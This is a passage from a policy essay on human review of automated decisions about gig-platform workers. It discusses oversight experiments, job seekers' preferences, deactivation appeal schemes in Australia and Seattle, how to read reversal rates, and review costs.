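Even good records can be hard to interpret. If reviewers uphold 196 of 200 decisions, the software may be very accurate or the reviewers may be approving decisions without checking them. The platform could add 20 invented cases that contain clear mistakes. The low reversal rate looks more credible if the reviewers catch 18 of them, but not if they catch only three. The EDPS recommends planting anomalies like these, as long as the tests do not affect real people or impair reviewers' performance. Such tests would be useful because clear standards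 for "effective" oversight are still lacking, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out.

### Whether people correct automated advice

Doubts about human oversight are older than the platform laws. In 2022 Ben Green critiqued policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Later researchers cite Green on the problem that reviewers may defer to the recommendation they are supposed to check. The EDPS (2025) lists several assumptions about oversight that it considers mistaken, including that operators have the authority to decide and that people and machines work better together.

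The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with professionals. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers and play a game in which they could return money lent to them, then trained software to predict who would do well. They then asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose between applicants in 12 pairs, and paid them according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

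The professionals fell into three groups: 460 chose without AI, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Professionals given the generic model were just as likely to follow it as the others were to follow the fair one. Even when a model's output clearly favoured one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. But the generic model still shifted the professionals from favouring women, as they had without AI, to favouring men.

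Most participants would have earned more by always following the software, so they also rejected useful advice. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the researchers did not set aside any applicants for a final test of the models, and the software might do worse with new people. Participants sometimes overrode good advice to suit their own preferences, and sometimes let biased advice influence them. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

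In follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the software. This suggests that a platform should tell its reviewers in writing that it wants them to reverse wrong decisions. Protecting them from punishment may not be enough if they believe their job is to defend the company.

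People may follow biased advice more readily when the choice is close. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants picked three of five candidates to interview, over four rounds. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, while names and affiliations signalled their race. The first round had no AI advice, and the others had simulated advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Participants' choices came to mirror the bias. Because the qualified candidates were equally good, participants could follow the advice without choosing a weaker candidate.

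In both experiments, people received advice before making a decision, and nobody affected had complained. The courier's reviewer has an easier task in one respect, because the courier has pointed to a particular mistake. Checking whether a photo shows the right door is simpler than noticing that a model underrates women. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against relying on reviewers to detect discrimination than against using them to settle disputes of fact. A platform could still reduce the software's influence by showing reviewers the courier's evidence first and the fraud score only after they have formed a view.

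### How affected people judge human review

Workers might want a human review because it corrects mistakes, or because they consider it fairer whatever the result. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, tried to separate these reasons. They showed 1,919 job seekers in the United States eight pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be judged by. The researchers randomly varied the systems' features, including how often each one wrongly rejected qualified applicants.

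| Change to the system | Increase in the chance that a job seeker chose it |
|---|---|
| A human decides after AI suggestions, instead of AI alone | 28.7 percentage points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human decides after AI screening, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
| A human reviews the case after a rejection | 15.6 points |
| The applicant can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 points |
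| The system gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 points |
| The system has an independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Applicants valued a review about as much when the error rate was 10% as when it was 30%. If they wanted a review only to correct errors, they should have valued it more at the higher rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that people may value such procedures partly for their own sake. They also note that applicants may trust a review less when a system makes many mistakes, which could hide the extra value of correcting them.

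The experiment also found no sign that job seekers valued a human review less when a human had already taken part in the first decision. They valued it slightly more, by 2.5 points, though this difference disappeared under another statistical method.

These were hypothetical choices about hiring, and the reviews required no time or effort. A courier who has lost her income may care more about speed. Wang and colleagues cite Lyons and colleagues, who found in 2022 that rejected borrowers gave more weight to the type and speed of a review than to who the reviewer was. They also cite Yurrita and colleagues, who found that adding a human supervisor to an automated lending decision did not make it seem fairer.

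Platforms should be careful about using workers' satisfaction as proof that their reviews work. In a 1977 study by Folger, cited by Wang and colleagues, people felt less injustice when they had a say, even if it did not improve the outcome. A polite review process could therefore score well in a worker survey without ever correcting a mistake.

### When AI drafts the reply

Neither the Directive nor the Convention forbids a reviewer from using AI to write the substantiated reply. The software could help the courier by translating the reply into her language or by alerting the reviewer to one of her points that the draft doesn't address.

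The bigger risk is that software also proposes the outcome. The reviewer would then be checking automated advice again, with the weaknesses that the experiments found. If an automated decision-making system supports the refusal to reopen the courier's account, Article 11 arguably covers that refusal too, and she could ask for a review of it.

Software can also produce convincing reasons that nobody had. Suppose the courier sends a receipt to show that she signed in from a second phone because she had broken the first. The software drafts a letter saying that the platform examined the receipt and found it insufficient, and the reviewer sends it without opening the attachment. The letter looks more thorough than a one-line refusal, but the claim that the platform examined the receipt is false, and the courier cannot tell.

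A platform could prevent much of this by making reviewers record the outcome and their main reasons before the software writes anything. It should keep those notes and a log of the files the reviewers opened. If the dispute reached court, the judge could compare the letter with the notes.

### Whether a person has to do it

Someone who insists on a human reviewer can argue as follows:

1. A worker who loses pay or an account should have her case reconsidered in the light of facts that the software missed or misread.
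2. A program that applies the same logic to the same data cannot do this.
3. Somebody must be answerable for the result.
4. A worker deserves to have a person listen to her before a company takes away her livelihood.
5. A person must therefore review the decision.

The second premise is true, but it rules out only a repeat of the first decision. A different program could examine the courier's photo, or check whether other phones had lost their signal in the same street. If it corrected more mistakes than people do, requiring a human reviewer would leave some workers without accounts they should have kept. Dalkilic observes that it is hard to tell whether humans are better than automated systems at avoiding discrimination. Wang and colleagues cite Sele and Chugunova (2024) for evidence that people can make automated decisions less accurate when they intervene.

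Suppose 1,000 couriers ask for a review of a closed account, and 300 of the closures are wrong. Human reviewers reverse 60% of the wrong closures and 10% of the right ones, while a program reverses 80% and 5%. The human reviewers restore 180 of the wrongly closed accounts and the program restores 240, so a rule that allowed only human review would leave 60 more couriers wrongly shut out.

These figures are invented. To obtain real ones, a platform would need people to investigate a sample of cases thoroughly and find out which closures were wrong. If the platform trained the program on past reviews instead, the program might learn the reviewers' mistakes and appear accurate because its decisions matched theirs.

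GPA (2025), a resolution of the Global Privacy Assembly, gives the third premise some official support by crediting meaningful human oversight with making institutions more accountable. But the platform is answerable for its decisions whether or not a person reviews them, and naming a reviewer can shift the blame to an employee who had little influence over the decision. SmarterArticles cites Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this, the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

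The fourth premise does not depend on accuracy, so a more accurate program does not refute it. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness, and the job seekers' preference for human involvement suggests that many people agree. Yet in the job seekers' experiment, a large cut in wrongful rejections affected their choices about as much as adding a human did. A courier might well give up a sympathetic hearing for a much better chance of getting her account back.

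A law could keep most of the advantages of both by letting software decide in the worker's favour but requiring a person for every refusal. This would fit Article 10(5), which requires a human to close an account but not to reopen one. In the example, the program would restore 240 wrongly closed accounts, perhaps within minutes, and reopen 35 others by mistake. People would review the remaining 725 cases. Even if they corrected only 30% of the 60 wrongful closures left, which are probably the hardest to spot, the number of accounts rightly restored would rise to 258. If they still mistakenly reversed 10% of the correct closures, the platform would wrongly reopen about 100 accounts in all, compared with 70 under human review alone. It could reduce these mistakes by having staff check a sample of the accounts that the program reopened.

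## What happens when workers ask for review

Most EU governments have not yet put the Platform Work Directive into national law, so nobody can measure how its right to a review works in practice. The best evidence comes from Australia and the United States, where drivers and couriers in some places can already challenge the loss of an account. These schemes give some idea of how many workers ask for a review, how long they wait and how often they win, but they provide little evidence about disputes over pay or shifts.

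### Australia's unfair deactivation claims

Since late February 2025, Australian platform workers have been able to ask the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, to overturn an unfair deactivation, whether software or a manager closed the account. According to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Closing Loopholes* (2026), the draft report of an independent review, a worker must have used the platform regularly for at least six months, earn less than A$183,100 a year and apply within 21 days. The tribunal can order the platform to restore the account and pay lost earnings, but cannot award other compensation.

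The Digital Labour Platform Deactivation Code, which took effect at the same time, covers the reasons a platform may close an account and the worker's chance to respond. A deactivation counts as unfair only if it is also inconsistent with the Code. Fair Work Mate's *Application by the Applicant*, a summary of one decision, describes an Uber Eats courier who lost because Uber had followed the Code. Uber had received three complaints about the courier's driving and sent a preliminary notice a week before closing the account.

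By the end of 2025, workers had made 380 claims and the tribunal had dismissed 63 of them, mostly because the applicants did not qualify. The six-month rule can be harsh. Another Fair Work Mate summary describes a driver who started on 8 November 2025 and lost their account on 3 May 2026, five days too early to claim. By 22 April 2026, the tribunal had ordered platforms to restore accounts and lost pay in eight cases.

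The figure for claims comes from the tribunal, which has no obvious stake in who wins. Eight orders, or 2% of claims, may understate how many workers succeeded, because most employment claims in Australia end without a ruling. In the last quarter of 2025, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*, the tribunal found that employers had unfairly dismissed 33 ordinary employees, while 4,030 claims were settled or otherwise ended without a decision. If deactivation claims follow a similar pattern, many drivers have recovered their accounts or given up without being counted among the eight.

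Uber closed driver Mohammad Shareef Hotak's account on 8 April 2025, and he filed a claim on 24 April, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Mohammad Shareef Hotak v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025). His union, the TWU, says in *Fair Work Commission Orders Lost Pay in Landmark Victory* (2025) that passengers had assaulted him after he told them to stop using drugs in his car. HR Leader reports that Uber restored his account in mid-May and then argued that the tribunal had no remedy left to order.

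The tribunal disagreed, because a platform could otherwise avoid paying lost earnings by restoring accounts whenever a case went badly. It ordered Uber to reactivate Hotak, who was already driving again, so that it could order lost pay. It also made Uber treat his work as continuous. Otherwise, Uber could have closed his account again before he had worked the six months needed for another claim. He returned to work about three weeks after filing, but he waited 152 days for the ruling, and the parties still had to agree on the amount of lost pay.

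HRD's *Uber Eats ordered to reinstate driver as automated dismissal fails Fair Work* (2026) reports that Uber Eats' software removed Umair Ayyub, a delivery driver in Canberra, even though he had met an 85% performance target after a final warning. He won only on appeal, when three members of the tribunal ordered the company to reinstate him on 10 April 2026 and held that algorithms cannot replace human judgement in dismissals for poor performance.

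### Seattle and Washington State

Seattle's deactivation ordinance has applied to delivery couriers and other app-based workers since 1 January 2025. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance*, companies must share their deactivation policies with workers, give notice before most deactivations, provide the records behind them and let workers challenge them. Courthouse News' *Uber, Instacart fail in bid to block Seattle gig worker protections* reports that the ordinance also bars companies from closing an account solely because of a worker's average customer rating.

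Until 31 May 2027, Seattle can enforce only some of the procedural duties. After that date, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *What Deactivation Rights can the Office of Labor Standards enforce?*, it can also require companies to investigate fairly, keep penalties proportionate and prove that the worker more likely than not broke a policy. Complaints to the city before then can establish whether companies followed the required steps, but not how many account closures were wrong.

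Uber and the grocery delivery company Instacart tried to block the ordinance, arguing that it unconstitutionally regulates their speech. In *Uber Technologies, Inc. v. City of Seattle* (2026), decided on 4 March, a divided Ninth Circuit federal appeals court refused to suspend the ordinance while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *Uber, Instacart Lose Appeal to Block Seattle Gig Worker Law* (2026) reports the majority's view that the ordinance regulates conduct, and that any speech it affects is commercial speech, which has weaker protection. The companies asked the court to reconsider the ruling, and Morse's *Seattle Fights Uber, Instacart Bid To Undo 9th Circ. Gig Ruling* (2026) reports that the city opposed this in June. The dispute could affect other American laws that give workers a right to reasons, since they also make companies write things they would rather not write.

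An older Seattle scheme has produced more useful results. Between July 2021 and January 2023, a resolution centre run by the Drivers Union helped ride-hail drivers challenge deactivations, through arbitration if necessary. *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a University of Washington study, is based on about 1,400 cases, a survey of 134 drivers and focus groups with 16. According to The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*, about 80% of the drivers the centre helped got their accounts back, and the median time was 111 days.

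The union ran the centre and worked with the researchers, so it had an interest in a high success rate. Case records are harder to exaggerate than drivers' memories, but drivers with strong cases may have been more likely to seek help. The 80% success rate applies only to drivers who reached the centre, and the rate would probably be lower among all drivers who lost an account.

The same union now runs a centre for the whole state, under a contract described in the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*. State law forbids ride-hail companies from funding or controlling it. Drivers can appeal if they lose access for at least three consecutive days. Uber's agreement with the centre covers about 35,000 drivers, according to GeekWire's *Uber inks first-in-the-nation deal with Washington state for driver appeal process*. The department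 says Uber must answer requests for information within two weeks, and the two sides have 30 days to settle the appeal informally. If they fail, Uber must show just cause, and a third party resolves the dispute.

The agreement excludes deactivations for fraud, assault, harassment, discrimination and driving under the influence. If these rules covered the courier, she could not appeal against the 48-hour lockout in event (e), because it is too short, or the closed account in event (f), because the platform attributes it to fraud. Yet a mistaken fraud score is a strong reason to want a review. Australian law would protect her better against the account closure, because the platform would have to prove the fraud if it relied on serious misconduct. The lockout would probably be lawful in Australia, since a platform can suspend a worker for up to seven business days if it reasonably suspects dishonesty.

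### What deactivated workers report

Surveys include workers who never complain to a tribunal, but most come from organisations with an interest in the dispute. WageIndicator cites a 2023 survey of 900 current drivers, published by the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of American unions. In the previous year, 40% of them had lost access to an account and 56% had been threatened with deactivation. Uber, by contrast, told Work-Bites that it had permanently deactivated fewer than 2% of its New York drivers in half a year (*NYC App-Based Drivers*).

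Both figures could be accurate. Drivers may count a two-day lockout as a deactivation, while Uber counted only permanent closures at one company in one city. The survey covered people who were still driving, so it missed those who lost their only account and never returned. Neither figure shows how many closures were wrong.

There is less evidence about appeals. A survey by the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, which represents drivers, found 86 people who had appealed to Lyft. Lyft replied that the findings "aren't representative", and it has a point, since drivers with a grievance have more reason to answer a union's questions. But Lyft also has an interest in casting doubt on the results, and it could resolve the question by publishing how many drivers appealed and how many it reinstated. The Human Rights Watch survey in Texas does not show how appeals turned out, because its figure for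 workers who were later cleared does not separate those who asked for a review from those the company cleared on its own initiative.

Some drivers seem to get no real answer. *Driven Out By AI*, a report on Uber by the campaign group Action Center on Race and the Economy, says that deactivated drivers end up in "chatbot hell". A more reliable survey would pick people at random from a platform's complete list of deactivated accounts and ask whether they had appealed, who had replied and whether the reply dealt with what they wrote. Only the platforms have those lists, so a regulator would probably have to order them to cooperate.

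### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 accounts, 8% of the workers ask for a review, and 40% of those requests succeed. The platform then reviews 800 suspensions and corrects 320. A critic can't conclude from this that 40% of all the suspensions were wrong, and the platform can't conclude that only 3.2% were, because nobody has reviewed the other 9,200.

The reversal rate is 40% regardless of how many of those 9,200 suspensions were wrong. If a tenth were wrong, 920 errors would go uncorrected. Adding the 320 corrected decisions gives at least 1,240 wrong suspensions, of which the reviews caught about a quarter. If only one in a hundred were wrong, 92 errors would go uncorrected, and the reviews would have caught most of the wrong suspensions.

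A higher reversal rate need not mean a better review. Suppose the platform makes its form easier to find and requests double to 1,600. Many of the new requests are weak, so the reversal rate falls from 40% to 25%, but the platform now corrects 400 decisions, 80 more than before. The rate can also fall because hurried reviewers reject requests without reading them.

The platform could estimate the missing number by investigating a random sample of the undisputed suspensions. If it checked 200 and found 20 mistakes, the best estimate of the error rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. That would mean about 550 to 1,300 uncorrected errors among the 9,200. The range is wide but much more informative than the reversal rate, and an outside investigator could do the work in a few weeks.

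A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was factually wrong. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) describes an Australian driver whom three passengers accused of speeding, in one case by nearly 50 km/h. Uber said its records put him at 93 km/h in a 60 km/h zone on one trip and 89 km/h in a 40 km/h zone on another. The tribunal ordered his reactivation because Uber had not produced enough raw data to support the speeds it claimed, the passengers did not testify, and the driver's denials held up in cross-examination. It also found that Uber had told him too little about the complaints for him to respond properly.

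The case counts as one reversal whether the driver was innocent or Uber failed to prove a true accusation. Uber appealed and argued that the ruling endangered passengers. The union that represented the driver blamed Uber for relying on algorithms and opaque procedures.

The standard of proof therefore affects the figures a good deal. The tribunal requires stronger evidence for more serious allegations. Four of the eight Australian reactivation orders involved allegations of serious misconduct, including sexual harassment or assault in three cases. Uber wants the legal test to be only whether a platform had reasonable grounds for its belief, and the draft review saw merit in this. The reversal rate would then probably fall even if platforms made just as many mistakes. WESNET, an organisation working on violence against women, told the review that victims should not have to testify. That is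 a serious concern, but a hearing could protect complainants, for instance by letting them give evidence privately, without lowering the standard for every kind of complaint.

### Why workers do not ask

Workers can lose a lot of income while they wait for a review. At €270 a week, the invented courier would lose about €4,280 in 111 days, the median time in the Seattle study. Of the 134 drivers surveyed in that study, 87% said they relied on ride-hail income for basic needs. A driver who depends on that income has to find other work quickly, and may then have less reason to continue with the appeal. Even if the worker is eventually awarded lost earnings, that money isn't available for rent during the wait. One driver in a Fair Work Mate summary recovered A$10,609.53, but Uber had suspended the account in November 2025 and did not restore it until late July 2026.

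Language can be as much of an obstacle as money. The Drivers Union's *2021 Annual Narrative Report* argues that rights "have little impact" unless drivers also get support, including services in their own languages, advice and direct representation. The union has an interest in this conclusion because it provides such services under contract, but the conclusion is still convincing because a driver who cannot understand a deactivation notice will struggle to write a precise reply.

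The effect of fear is harder to measure because the appeal figures leave out workers who are too afraid to appeal. Most of the drivers in the 2023 survey had accepted rides that felt unsafe because they were afraid to refuse. Such drivers may also be afraid to accuse the company of a mistake, especially if their account is still open and the dispute is only about pay.

A union can reduce some of these burdens. *FareShare (2025)*, a study of a software tool for the Drivers Union, reports that staff used to spend 25 minutes collecting a driver's past earnings and two to three hours preparing each report on lost wages. The tool cut the collection time to two and a half minutes and the preparation time to two minutes. It also let the union's legal team check the platform's figures independently. The researchers were evaluating software they had built, but the saving is plausible because most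 of the work was copying and adding numbers.

An organisation that handles hundreds of appeals can also notice patterns that one driver cannot, such as a sudden rise in failed face checks among people who use the same phone model. It may screen out hopeless cases, which saves reviewers time and raises the reversal rate. But a centre that handles only lost accounts could do little about the courier's €36 pay cut. For ordinary decisions about pay and hours, she would need a union or a public body with a wider remit.

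### What review would cost

We can estimate the cost of a right to review using the earlier example of a platform with 10,000 couriers. Every four weeks it delivers 2.4 million orders and makes about 7.2 million everyday decisions about them. We assume a reviewer's time costs €35 an hour, including overheads.

A narrow definition of "significant" covers only the 200 refused payments and closed or suspended accounts. We assume that workers dispute half of them, a deliberately high share, and that each review takes 90 minutes. A broad definition also covers the 7.2 million everyday decisions, which we assume take 15 minutes each to review. The last two rows below give the extra cost of including those decisions.

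| Decisions covered | Share disputed | Requests | Staff hours | Cost | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 grave decisions | Half | 100 | 150 | €5,250 | 0.2 cents |
| 7.2 million everyday decisions | 1 in 2,000 | 3,600 | 900 | €31,500 | 1.3 cents |
| 7.2 million everyday decisions | 1 in 200 | 36,000 | 9,000 | €315,000 | 13.1 cents |

Even if each review of a grave decision took four hours instead of 90 minutes, the narrow right would still cost only €14,000, or about 0.6 cents an order. A lawmaker who limits the right to closed accounts and missing pay therefore cannot easily use cost to justify weak procedures.

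Under the broad right, if couriers disputed one decision in 2,000, each courier would ask for a review about once every 11 weeks, and the extra cost would be roughly 0.3% of couriers' pay. If they disputed one in 200, each would ask almost once a week, and reviews would cost nearly as much per order as the platform saved from the 15-cent pay cut in event (b). Couriers are unlikely to ask that often unless a pricing change affects many of them at once.

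These estimates leave out the cost of building the complaints system, keeping records and handling disputes that reach an outside body. Public spending figures are hard to use to estimate these costs. Australia gave its tribunal A$4.3 million a year for its new work on platforms, but that money also pays for setting minimum standards for platform workers, so dividing it by the number of deactivation claims would overstate the cost of each claim.

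Large online services already handle far more complaints. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online content, users can challenge the removal of a post or the suspension of an account, and the biggest social networks receive millions of such complaints. A removed post may take a minute to judge, so the comparison is some guide to volume but little guide to how often a courier's complaint would succeed. The Act also requires companies to publish how many complaints they receive, the median time they take to handle them and how many decisions they reverse. The Platform Work Directive has no such requirement, but a national law could add one at little cost.

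Request rates may not stay low if workers use AI to write their requests. *Change at the Commission* (2026), from Australia's Fair Work Commission, gives early research results indicating that a significant proportion of applicants in unfair dismissal and similar claims use AI in their applications. A courier who would have lost half an hour's pay by disputing €4.50 can now have a clear complaint drafted in her own language in a minute. Platforms would then receive more requests, both well-founded and weak, and those that had budgeted for few would need more reviewers.
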